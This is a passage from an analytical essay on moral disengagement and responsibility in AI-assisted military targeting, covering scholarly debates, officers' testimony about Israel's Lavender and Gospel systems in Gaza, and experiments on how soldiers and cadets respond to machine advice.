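In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) explains why officials find such methods attractive. He traces American cost-benefit analysis to the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Railways and electricity companies then attacked its figures at congressional hearings. The worst fight was over a dam on the Kings River in California. The Corps would build the dam if the main benefit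 was flood control, and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, would build it if the main benefit was irrigation. Each agency calculated the benefits by its own method, and their results contradicted each other. The government eventually moved to uniform rules.

Porter concludes that officials adopt strict rules of calculation when others do not trust their judgement. They gain authority by appearing to have no choice, which he calls power "grounded in a presumption of impotence". Colonel Gersten's account of the limits on civilian deaths fits this well, since he said commanders wanted a number to use against "second guessers". A commander who says he judged a man to be a militant invites questions about his judgement, but if he says the man scored above the cut-off, he can refer those questions to whoever built the score.

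Porter's argument concerns defence against critics, while Bandura's concerns defence against one's own conscience. The two need not go together, because an officer can cite a score to an inquiry and still feel guilty about the strike. The military case is also more worrying than that of the Corps, because targeting scores are usually secret. The Corps had to explain its sampling and its assumptions about interest rates to hostile companies, which made it harder for the Corps to do as it liked. An officer can have the protection of a number without that public scrutiny.

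*Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) makes a related point about bank loans. A rejected applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons and complain to a supervisor, but may get no reasons from a computer. People on a target list can't ask for reasons or complain, even if human analysts drew up the list. If a computer draws it up instead, the lawyers and commanders who might have questioned an analyst may get no reasons either.

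### Accuracy, hatred and excuses

People who trust a machine's neutrality may believe that it is more accurate than people, that it has no hatred, and that following it excuses the user. These claims are separate, so even if a program were accurate and free of hatred, following it might still not excuse the user.

Larry Lewis found that misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties American forces were responsible for in Afghanistan, so a program that identified people better could save many lives. If human analysts wrongly identify 10 men in every 100 and a program wrongly identifies five, that is a good reason to use the program. But if an officer approves all 100 names without checking them, five men die by mistake, and somebody has decided that five is acceptable. The program's accuracy also has no bearing on whether to bomb the other 95 at home with their families.

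A targeting program can reproduce the prejudices of the people who build it, even though software feels no hatred. Those people choose the examples it learns from, decide who counts as a militant and set the cut-off for selecting a target. The program's lack of feeling will make any prejudice harder to notice.

Relying on a machine is sometimes a partial excuse. We blame a doctor less for a wrong diagnosis if she relied on a blood test that is nearly always right, provided she had good reason to trust it for that kind of patient and made the checks she could. Even then, the excuse covers only the factual mistake. An officer is no less responsible for deciding to attack because a machine reliably identified the target.

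Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller, who defend autonomous weapons, argue that such weapons do not decide anything and only carry out what people have decided. If they are right, no one can avoid responsibility by saying that the machine decided.

Other people may not accept the excuse. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for accidents with automated systems lands on the nearest human operator, who had little knowledge or control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer could therefore feel excused when he approves a machine's recommendation, but later find that others still hold him responsible.

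The feeling of permission that a calculation gives is different from moral licensing, a laboratory effect in which people who have just done something good feel freer to behave badly. Licensing might apply to an officer who feels that choosing an accurate bomb has earned him leeway. An officer who relies on a score hasn't done a good deed, but feels that the choice was fair or was not his. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce a well-known licensing result and failed, although their review of 91 studies the following year found a modest average effect.

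### Calm machines and cold systems

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for machines without emotions. In a 2009 book and later articles, he argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the situation is unclear. Its designers can leave out fear, anger and the wish for revenge. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to have done so.

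Arkin also hoped that robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to a story one already believes. His example was the Vincennes shootdown, which Cummings had blamed on the display. The drone crew above Uruzgan would have been an even better example. He thought robots might do better than people, who set a low standard, but he did not claim they would be perfect.

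In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) reply that this picture of human wrongdoing is too narrow. They accept that rage and fear cause many atrocities, but argue that calm, well-organized people have carried out some of the worst. In the Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener swept the countryside in drives organized like a sporting shoot and measured success by the weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. Nazi camp staff sorted prisoners by coloured triangles on their uniforms. In Vietnam, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his staff believed that enough data would make the war controllable, while troops treated almost anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy.

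Renic and Schwarz's article applies Kelman's three processes to autonomous weapons, though its conclusion extends to "AI-infused killing more broadly". Kelman meant authorization by superiors, but they think a machine with no rank can also authorize killing, because people regard it as neutral and cleverer than they are. Operators who have seconds to respond concentrate on the procedure, which makes killing routine. The software reduces the target to a pattern of data, and the people who work with it lose some of their own capacity to act as moral agents.

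My Lai gives some support to each side, because emotion contributed to both the killing and the effort to stop it. Many of the soldiers were angry and frightened after losing friends, and a machine would have felt neither anger nor fear. But Hugh Thompson, who stopped some of the killing, was moved by a child about the age of his own son.

Arkin's argument is also much weaker when applied to decision support rather than autonomous weapons. The software may have no anger, but the officer who approves its recommendation and the general who sets the rules can both be furious. Reading an unemotional list may even convince the officer that he is calm.

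### How far the comparison with earlier killing goes

Machine-assisted targeting shares several features with the historical cases. Staff sort people into categories, divide the work into small tasks and carry it out without passion. Software can also sort a whole population quickly, which no card index could. But classification, division of labour and detachment are very common. Hospital staff classify patients, divide up their care and try to stay calm. The law of war lets soldiers kill by category, since anyone in an enemy uniform is usually a lawful target whatever his character. The American procedure for estimating civilian harm is also cold and systematic, and it can save lives. These features don't make a killing wrong, but they can mean that fewer people stop to object when it is.

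Renic and Schwarz accept much of this. They place systematic violence on a spectrum from the unproblematic to the genocidal, and describe the violence of autonomous weapons as "not morally close" to the mass killings of the twentieth century. They object to systems in which calculation, classification and efficiency come before everything else.

The comparison is weakest for the Holocaust. Nazi officials meant to kill every Jew they could reach, including infants, and had stripped their victims of legal protection. An air force that follows the law chooses people for what it believes they do in the war, and must try to spare everyone else. This difference matters for conscience as well as law. An analyst who finds that a program has marked a child can report it as an error by her own army's standards, whereas a clerk who found a small child on a deportation list had found nothing that broke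 the rules.

That protection lasts only as long as the army keeps to its aims. A government that wanted civilians dead could use the same program, and staff who saw only their own part of the work might be slow to notice. I think this is the most serious part of Renic and Schwarz's warning, and it does not depend on comparing today's targeting officers to camp guards.

Vietnam is a closer match. American commanders were trying to defeat an armed enemy, and did great harm by relying on crude categories and a measure of success that rewarded killing. The drone campaign is closer still. Renic and Schwarz quote an intelligence source who said a hunted person becomes "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning a phone number or similar identifier, and that analysts eventually stop using the person's name. But in both cases people did this before machine recommendations were in regular use.

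A further weakness is that Renic and Schwarz selected systematic campaigns that ended badly, which cannot show how often systems weaken restraint. The British Reaper squadrons also worked within a strict system, and their crews regularly refused shots. Anyone who blames systematization itself would have to explain why it had the opposite effect there. What the rules required, and how seriously commanders took them, may matter more than how systematic the killing was.

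### The car wash and the loss of practice

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US defence institute, Filler (2026) agrees that machines feel no wish for revenge but adds that they cannot recognize mercy. He warns that layers of computation, confidence scores and procedural checks can work as a "moral car wash", leaving leaders feeling that a strike was technically authorized and not personally theirs. He imagines a leader reasoning that the system had certified the risk as acceptable.

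Filler denies that AI creates a gap in responsibility. In his view, a commander who accepts an algorithm's output without question is doing the same as one who orders an attack on an unverified report. He compares this with the navy's rule that a captain answers for a collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. On this view, people who give up their judgement to a machine remain responsible. Senior leaders may also plead ignorance of the system and let their subordinates take the blame, which would produce Elish's crumple zone.

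Filler's chapter is more even-handed than the phrase "moral car wash" suggests. He argues that if a tested AI tool would spare more civilians, a commander who refuses it to keep her own hands clean is accepting avoidable deaths. He also thinks detailed computer records could make it easier to hold people to account, if someone uses them. He offers no testimony from commanders who have experienced the car wash effect, so the chapter describes a temptation without showing how common it is.

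*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (Güneysu, 2026) applies Kelman's three processes much as Renic and Schwarz do and adds the idea of moral deskilling. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had argued that moral judgement is a skill people acquire through practice. If machines make the difficult choices, soldiers get less practice, and new recruits may never become good at it.

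Deskilling differs from moral disengagement in that a deskilled officer might judge a strike badly even when she tries to be careful, whereas a disengaged officer still has her standards and could apply them. Deskilling would also need a different remedy, since reminding an officer that she is responsible would not give her the skill. Researchers could look for deskilling by taking the software away and testing whether experienced users judge cases worse than officers who never used it.

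Critics doubt that deskilling will happen. Nigel Biggar expects soldiers to become "differently skilled", and Guha and Galliott call Vallor's prediction speculative. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, and that armies are unlikely to be an exception. That makes military deskilling plausible, but a nurse who loses some technical skill has not necessarily lost moral judgement. Alexander questions the assumption of distance common in this literature, arguing that people who work closely with machines can become morally "enmeshed" with them and feel more exposed to guilt.

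Güneysu believes that early signs of moral deskilling have appeared among Israeli soldiers in Gaza, some of whom mocked the dead and the bereaved. One soldier had a large building blown up on camera as a birthday present for his two-year-old daughter. This is poor evidence for the effects of targeting software. Soldiers on the ground did these things, and Güneysu does not show that they had used the software. Their behaviour was also gleeful and vengeful, the opposite of the cold violence that Renic and Schwarz describe. Güneysu mentions Israel's older, already harsh rules for dealing with Palestinian crowds, and says that more research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanization comes from AI.

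## Officers' testimony about the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza (2021–2025)

The debate over moral buffers long lacked testimony from people who had chosen targets with a machine's help. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers supplied some about the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240 on 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham used the officers' accounts in *‘Lavender’* (2024), written for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He reported that the army had used software to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians for assassination, with little human oversight.

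### The plan for a target machine

In 2021, before the war, Yossi Sariel published *The Human-Machine Team* under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. That year he also took command of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA. Sariel complained of a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in deciding whether to approve them. He wrote that an army could not produce enough targets per day in wartime, however many people it assigned to the work. He proposed a machine that would look for hundreds or thousands of features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. It could produce tens of thousands of targets, and humans would still decide whether to attack them.

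"Bottleneck", like "servicing", is a factory word. Approval is where an officer can stop a strike on grounds of conscience, and an army that thinks of this step as a bottleneck will tend to see hesitation there as delay.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), one of the three systems that matter most in the officers' accounts, proposed buildings and other physical objects as targets. According to The Washington Post, it combined the results of hundreds of algorithms that searched intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. An analyst was supposed to vet each proposal before a senior officer added it to the "target bank", the army's store of researched targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year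 and that the machine generated 100 a day. The army first used the Gospel in its 11-day war with Hamas in May 2021. IEMed (2025), a Spanish research institute's yearbook, dates the first combat use of Fire Factory, a system for planning air strikes quickly, to the same year.

Lavender learned the habits of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group, and then rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. SKYNET had scored phone users in Pakistan in much the same way.

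The "Where's Daddy?" system tracked people marked as targets and alerted a targeting officer when one entered his family's home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Most targeting jargon obscures the victims, but this name is a child's question, so whoever chose it evidently knew that the targets had children at home.

### From a score to a house

In earlier wars, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom it could kill at home even if civilians were nearby. Analysts cross-checked the evidence of his rank, found his address and phone, and confirmed that he was home. After 7 October, according to Abraham, the army treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters, so it did not know who they were.

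Lavender supplied the names, and at its peak its list had about 37,000 people on it. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list. The sources said that from then on their superiors in effect asked them to treat a marking as an order, and that they did not have to look at the evidence behind it.

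For junior militants, the only check the sources described was that the target was a man. The military wings had no women members, so a woman on the list was presumably a mistake. An officer could do the check by listening to the target's voice. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. The check could not catch a man whom the software had marked by mistake. According to B., most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or somebody else. Lavender also marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. One source who had worked with the team that trained it said the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The drone crew above Uruzgan had also treated being male as a sign of membership,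 without being prompted by software.

Three sources said that the army killed junior targets only with unguided bombs, to save expensive guided ones. It would spare a junior militant in a high-rise, because killing him there required an expensive bomb, but could destroy a house of a few floors with everyone in it. One source said the army allowed up to 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and another said up to 20. To kill some senior commanders, the army approved strikes that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. One source put the figure at about 300 for the attack on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's brigade in central Gaza.

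Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. In one case, officers learned that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. He had moved by then, and two other families with children were in the building. The army also stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets. Intelligence staff had once listened to relatives' phone calls to find out, as Dana did before the war. Now they received a report on whether the building had blown up, and often did not know whether the target was dead.

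### 3,700 people and 206 hours

If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, that is 3,700 people. This assumes that the error rate in the sample applied to the whole list. A sample of 400 would leave a margin of about three percentage points either way, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. The changing cut-off is a bigger problem, because people with lower scores are more likely to be mistakes. B. said that the size of the list depended on "where you set the bar". If the army drew its sample under a stricter cut-off than the one that produced the 37,000, the figure of 3,700 is too low.

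The calculation also assumes that the staff who checked the sample were right, and that "affiliated with Hamas" meant belonging to its military wing. There is some reason to doubt the second assumption. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives American and Israeli pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members of that wing. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, more than the highest of these estimates. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but so could people with looser ties to Hamas. The figure of 3,700 also refers to people marked, not people killed, and there is no public count of how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

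An error rate of 10% is much lower than that of the invented "99% right" profile, because militants were far more common in Gaza than in that example. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million people, that is about 0.16% of the population, close to the 0.18% in SKYNET's early test.

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. That assumes officers checked each person once, at B.'s pace, and did nothing else on the file. Other officers were slower, according to the Washington Post's sources, who said that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours.

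The officer who most clearly defended the method told Abraham that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock in the early days. Divided among them, the 206 hours of checks come to 41 minutes each. Spending an hour on every name would have taken each soldier about 123 hours, or just over ten 12-hour shifts. They had other targets to vet, and some strikes would have come too late. Even so, the checks seem to have been short more because of a decision about pace than because of a shortage of people.

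### The army's denial

The Israeli army (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. It said it used no artificial intelligence that identified terrorists or tried to predict whether a person was one. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

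A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, gives the army's account of how human review works. The Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst independently examines the basis for the suggestion, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then weighs the expected military advantage and civilian harm from that attack and decides whether to strike. According to the statement, army rules forbid relying on either tool alone. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the army has also claimed the Gospel reduces civilian casualties. It puts the number of targets struck by mid-December 2023 at more than 22,000.

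The army's statement that it has no system for predicting who is a terrorist is hard to believe. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. His unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He said the unit had used the system in May 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He stressed that humans made the decisions.

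The army's and the officers' accounts of human review may both be partly right, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts at least partly consistent, and suggests that such tools could be a useful first step if enough analysts examined each recommendation. In a December 2024 New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley reports that practice varied between units. Some officers accepted that a man was a militant only after they had heard him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, it was enough that Lavender listed him. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

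The Post reports that analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction. At the start of the war the army reduced this to one, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any. One person who knew the system thought it was acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

### How far to trust the six officers

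Six officers are a small sample, and readers cannot tell how typical they were or which units they served in. Officers who regret their work are probably more willing to talk to a magazine that opposes the war. B. said he agreed to speak partly because he thought the policy would endanger Israelis in the long run. The officers had a reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without approval is a crime in Israel.

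The Guardian's article adds little confirmation because it uses the same six testimonies. It attributes the remarks about the machine's coldness and the 20-second checks to two different people, while Abraham attributes both to B. This discrepancy is a reason for caution in treating B. as a portrait of a morally disengaged officer.

The New York Times and The Washington Post provide better support because they did their own interviews. The Times spoke to more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Some of them may also have spoken to Abraham. The newspapers' accounts agree with his on the main points: the higher limits, the reduced checks and the use of Lavender as sufficient evidence in at least some units. Neither newspaper confirms the figure of 37,000 or the 10% error rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*,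 published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

In September 2026, Mark (2026) reported in *Israeli whistleblowers say civilian deaths were built into Gaza targeting decisions* on a documentary film with testimony from 24 more insiders. According to Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), an article on a site that campaigns against the war, the film is called *NAZA* and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments. Testimony from 24 witnesses is harder to dismiss than testimony from six, but both groups are self-selected.

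### What the officers said about their own part

B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This is partly a reasonable argument about accuracy, since grieving soldiers can judge badly. But "the machine did it" is also an almost pure example of displacement of responsibility, because people had chosen the cut-off, approved the strike and dropped the bomb after the machine marked a name. B. did not explain what became easier, and he may have meant working through grief as much as killing.

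B.'s remark that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" resembles the execution team member's statement that it was not up to him to say yea or nay. It may have fairly described a 20-second check. But Lavender had authority only because commanders had given it some. In earlier wars, according to the Guardian's sources, staff discussed whether someone was a legitimate target and a legal adviser signed off the decision. An officer could now attribute the decision to a program instead of to those colleagues. The sources said the army did not require officers to read the raw intelligence, but none said it stopped anyone from doing so, and to that extent B. could have added some value and did not.

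Senior commanders had less opportunity to blame the machine, because they may not have known that it chose the target. A former senior official told the Post that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and that even the people preparing them may not have known. A commander may instead assume that an analyst has looked into the case, when the analyst has relied on the score. Responsibility is then diffused, because each could sincerely believe that the other had evaluated the target.

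Several officers spoke of mistakes as a rate. One said that even if you did not know the machine was right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it." If an officer approves 50 names in a day and the error rate is 10%, he should expect five mistakes. He doesn't know which five, so he need not be troubled by any particular death. Bandura would call this disregarding the consequences. The crew above Uruzgan at least had reports of a particular child to argue over. The officers who approved Lavender's names had no such evidence, and for junior targets the army had also stopped looking for it after strikes.

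Some of the harshest language has little to do with software. One officer called low-ranking militants "garbage targets", and another did not want to waste expensive bombs on "unimportant people". They were ranking people by military value, as staff did when they set different casualty limits for bin Laden and a local commander. The officer who coined "garbage targets" also used advantageous comparison when he said that striking them was more ethical than striking the evacuated high-rises the army destroyed only for deterrence.

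The machine's influence is clearer in a remark by an officer called C, who said that if something prevented an attack, you moved on to the next target because another 36,000 were waiting. This fits Kelman's idea of routinization well, since a long list of names leaves no natural pause in which someone might ask whether to continue.

### Pressure, and one officer's 1,200 names

Human superiors demanded the targets. B. recalled them shouting, "Bring us more targets," and on days with too few, his unit attacked people with lower scores. Five officers told the Times that their superiors encouraged them to propose a certain number of targets each day. American generals in Vietnam who wanted higher body counts had created a similar incentive without computers. With scores, though, officers could fill a quota by lowering the threshold, without having to stretch the evidence about any particular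 person.

The Conversation's *Gaza war* claims that systems like Lavender remove people's sense of responsibility for what a computer produces. One officer's testimony partly contradicts this. He said that on a day when there were fewer attacks, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". This made sense to him at the time, but he said, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," and noted that such decisions did not go to senior levels. He blames neither the software nor his superiors. He apparently felt little of the decision's weight when he made it, which fits the pattern of disengagement followed by delayed guilt, but his opinion of the war may also have changed since then. An officer of fairly low rank could put 1,200 people at risk in a day only because the list and the tracking software already existed.

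B. still had moral limits. He said the attack on a Hamas battalion commander on 2 December 2023, in which the army expected to kill more than 100 civilians, was psychologically unusual for him and crossed "some red line". He described the limits of 15 and five civilians mainly in terms of how much they slowed the work, and complained that five had made it "really difficult for us to attack". The rule seems to have changed how many expected civilian deaths it took for him to object morally.

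The officers also talked about revenge. One, called D., thought the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge", although nobody told him that revenge was the aim. Five senior officers told the Times that the mood was "harbu darbu", a Hebrew phrase from Arabic for attacking an enemy without restraint. Someone who wants revenge may think the killing is right, in which case he has not morally disengaged. The same officers described the work as both vengeful and cold, and both descriptions could be accurate if anger shaped the rules and the demand for targets while the staff who went through the lists felt little. B. described the early atmosphere as "painful and vindictive" and trusted the machine because it had no such feelings.

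### Which came first

The order of events helps to separate the software from the policy. The dates below come from the Times, except for the date of Lavender's approval, which comes from Abraham's sources.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Army leaders let mid-ranking officers attack the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. Warning shots on roofs become optional |
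| 8 October | They allow all strikes together to endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | They remove the daily limit |
| About 21 October | The army approves general use of Lavender's list |
| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes of that kind, except those on the most senior commanders |

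The limit of 20 was in force about two weeks before the army reportedly approved Lavender, so Lavender's approval did not cause it. In earlier conflicts, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk harming five civilians, and only rarely ten or more. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for one high-level terrorist. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, which then fell to five and rose again. The accounts differ on the exact figures but agree that the limit rose sharply in October 2023.

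The daily limit of 500 capped a running total, which the American thresholds did not. Military officials told the Times that they had meant it as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, thought mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. Once the limit was lifted, an officer could approve as many strikes as he believed were lawful.

Two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, show how much difference the rules alone could make. Before the army bombed his house in August 2014, officers telephoned two neighbours to warn them and then dropped a small projectile on the roof. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the air force bombed the house where he was visiting his siblings, without warning. According to his brother, the bomb killed him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old boy. It was a guided one-ton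 bomb, and Israel had known who al-Najjar was for years, so neither an inaccurate weapon nor a mistaken score explains the deaths.

The war of May 2021 allows a rough comparison because the army already had the Gospel and a system that scored people. It hit 450 targets with the help of data science. About 260 Palestinians died in Gaza in those 11 days, according to the UN. In the first 11 days of the 2023 war, Gaza's health ministry counted more than 3,000 dead. The software existed in both wars, but the aims, rules and public mood were very different. Just Security lists further causes of the high death toll in 2023, including Hamas hiding among civilians, tunnels under homes and schools, and larger bombs. Abraham's six sources also blamed Hamas's tactics for many civilian deaths, but said the army routinely bombed suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place.

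### What the software made possible

The order of 7 October made tens of thousands of junior fighters lawful targets in the army's view, but officers still had to find them. Eleven officers and officials told the Times that much of the pre-war target bank was used up within days. Without new targets, the bombing would have had to slow down. According to the Post, the Gospel quickly generated hundreds more, which let the campaign continue without a break. The software mainly increased the number of strikes and the rules mainly increased how many civilians could die in each one, so either change alone would have killed fewer people than the two did together.

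The officers disagree about dates, so it is hard to say how many deaths followed from Lavender in particular. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, most of these attacks happened before the army approved general use of the list.

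Software also helped officers to stay within the limits on paper. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times about a simple model that estimated how many civilians were in a building. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with the level before the war. It then assumed that people in the building had left at the same rate as their neighbours:

> civilians inside = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents who remain

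Sixteen members of the Malaka family lived in a house on the edge of Gaza City before the war. If 80% of the neighbourhood had left, the model would estimate that 3.2 people remained in the house. On 16 November 2023, 52 people were sheltering there when the air force hit it in an attack that the army said was aimed at a tunnel. Survivors counted at least 42 dead. An estimate of three would have been well within a mid-ranking officer's authority, but 52 was more than twice the highest standard limit.

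This model needed no advanced AI, since any clerk could have done the multiplication. The older method, watching the building or tracing the residents' phones, could take more than an hour. American special operations officers warned repeatedly from November 2023 that the model was producing disastrously wrong estimates. A soldier who evidently still cared who was inside told the Post that he was stunned by a similar calculation, which ignored dead batteries and children without phones.

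Some changes at Unit 8200 came years before the war, so anger cannot explain them. Under Sariel the unit cut its Arabic specialists, disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining, and removed several leaders who seemed to resist AI. Two former senior commanders, explaining why Israel failed to foresee the attack of 7 October, told the Post that these changes damaged a culture in which junior analysts could take a warning directly to senior commanders. The same damage could also have made it harder for a junior analyst to object to a strike.

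Later disclosures do not settle how much the machines contributed to the killing. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that an AI tool had analysed the phone calls of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and given his approximate location. The strikes that killed him in October 2023 also killed at least 125 other people, according to Airwars. The tool may explain how the army found him, but senior officers or politicians had to decide that so many deaths were acceptable. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when the health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The army disputed the figures. If everyone else was a civilian, about five civilians died for every fighter. This ratio cannot be used to judge Lavender, because some fighters were surely missing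 from the database and the death toll covers every kind of attack.

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The testimony partly supports this. Each strike had a suspected militant, an estimate of civilian deaths below the limit and an officer's approval, so anyone who looked at a single file could find a reason for the strike. D. said that every target was officially connected to Hamas, but that with a policy so permissive "it loses all meaning". A list that analysts had drawn up by hand would have looked just as lawful under the order of 7 October, but it would have been much shorter.

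## Experiments with cadets, officers and machine advice (2025–2026)

Several research teams have recently tested machine advice on cadets and serving soldiers, and some used human advice as a comparison. That comparison isn't possible for the war in Gaza, which can't be rerun with lists from analysts instead of Lavender.

Most of these experiments measured whether people follow the machine's advice. Displacement of responsibility means that people feel less responsible when they follow it. Either can happen without the other, so the rate of deference is only weak evidence for or against displacement.

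### Whether people follow the machine

The West Point experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* used pictures of aircraft. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a plane was their own side's or the enemy's. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change theirs. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 had been to university and were 25 or younger.

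| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures in the second row look low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. The third row gives a better idea of how often wrong advice from the AI misled people.

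The last row probably exaggerates distrust of the AI. The researchers say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But they analysed 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which the AI gave any advice. If they included all of those trials, they would have counted a cadet as averse to the algorithm even if he or she identified the plane correctly, saw the AI give the same answer and kept it.

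Cadets switched answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, a difference that chance could easily explain. They responded more to the adviser's described experience, switching in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they read that the adviser was still in training.

The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the cadets' results to their education. The experiment cannot establish this because it did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

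*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system that militaries use to choose targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, raises the possibility that people would defer to AI because it seems objective, much as B. trusted Lavender for being cold.

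According to Shereshevsky's account in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

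This is the strongest evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply defer to software, since the sample was large and came from an army that uses such systems. It is weaker evidence about conscience, because approval rates cannot show why participants preferred human advice. They may have doubted the software's accuracy or felt more exposed without a colleague to share the decision. The preference could itself be a sign of displacement, since a colleague, unlike a program, can accept responsibility.

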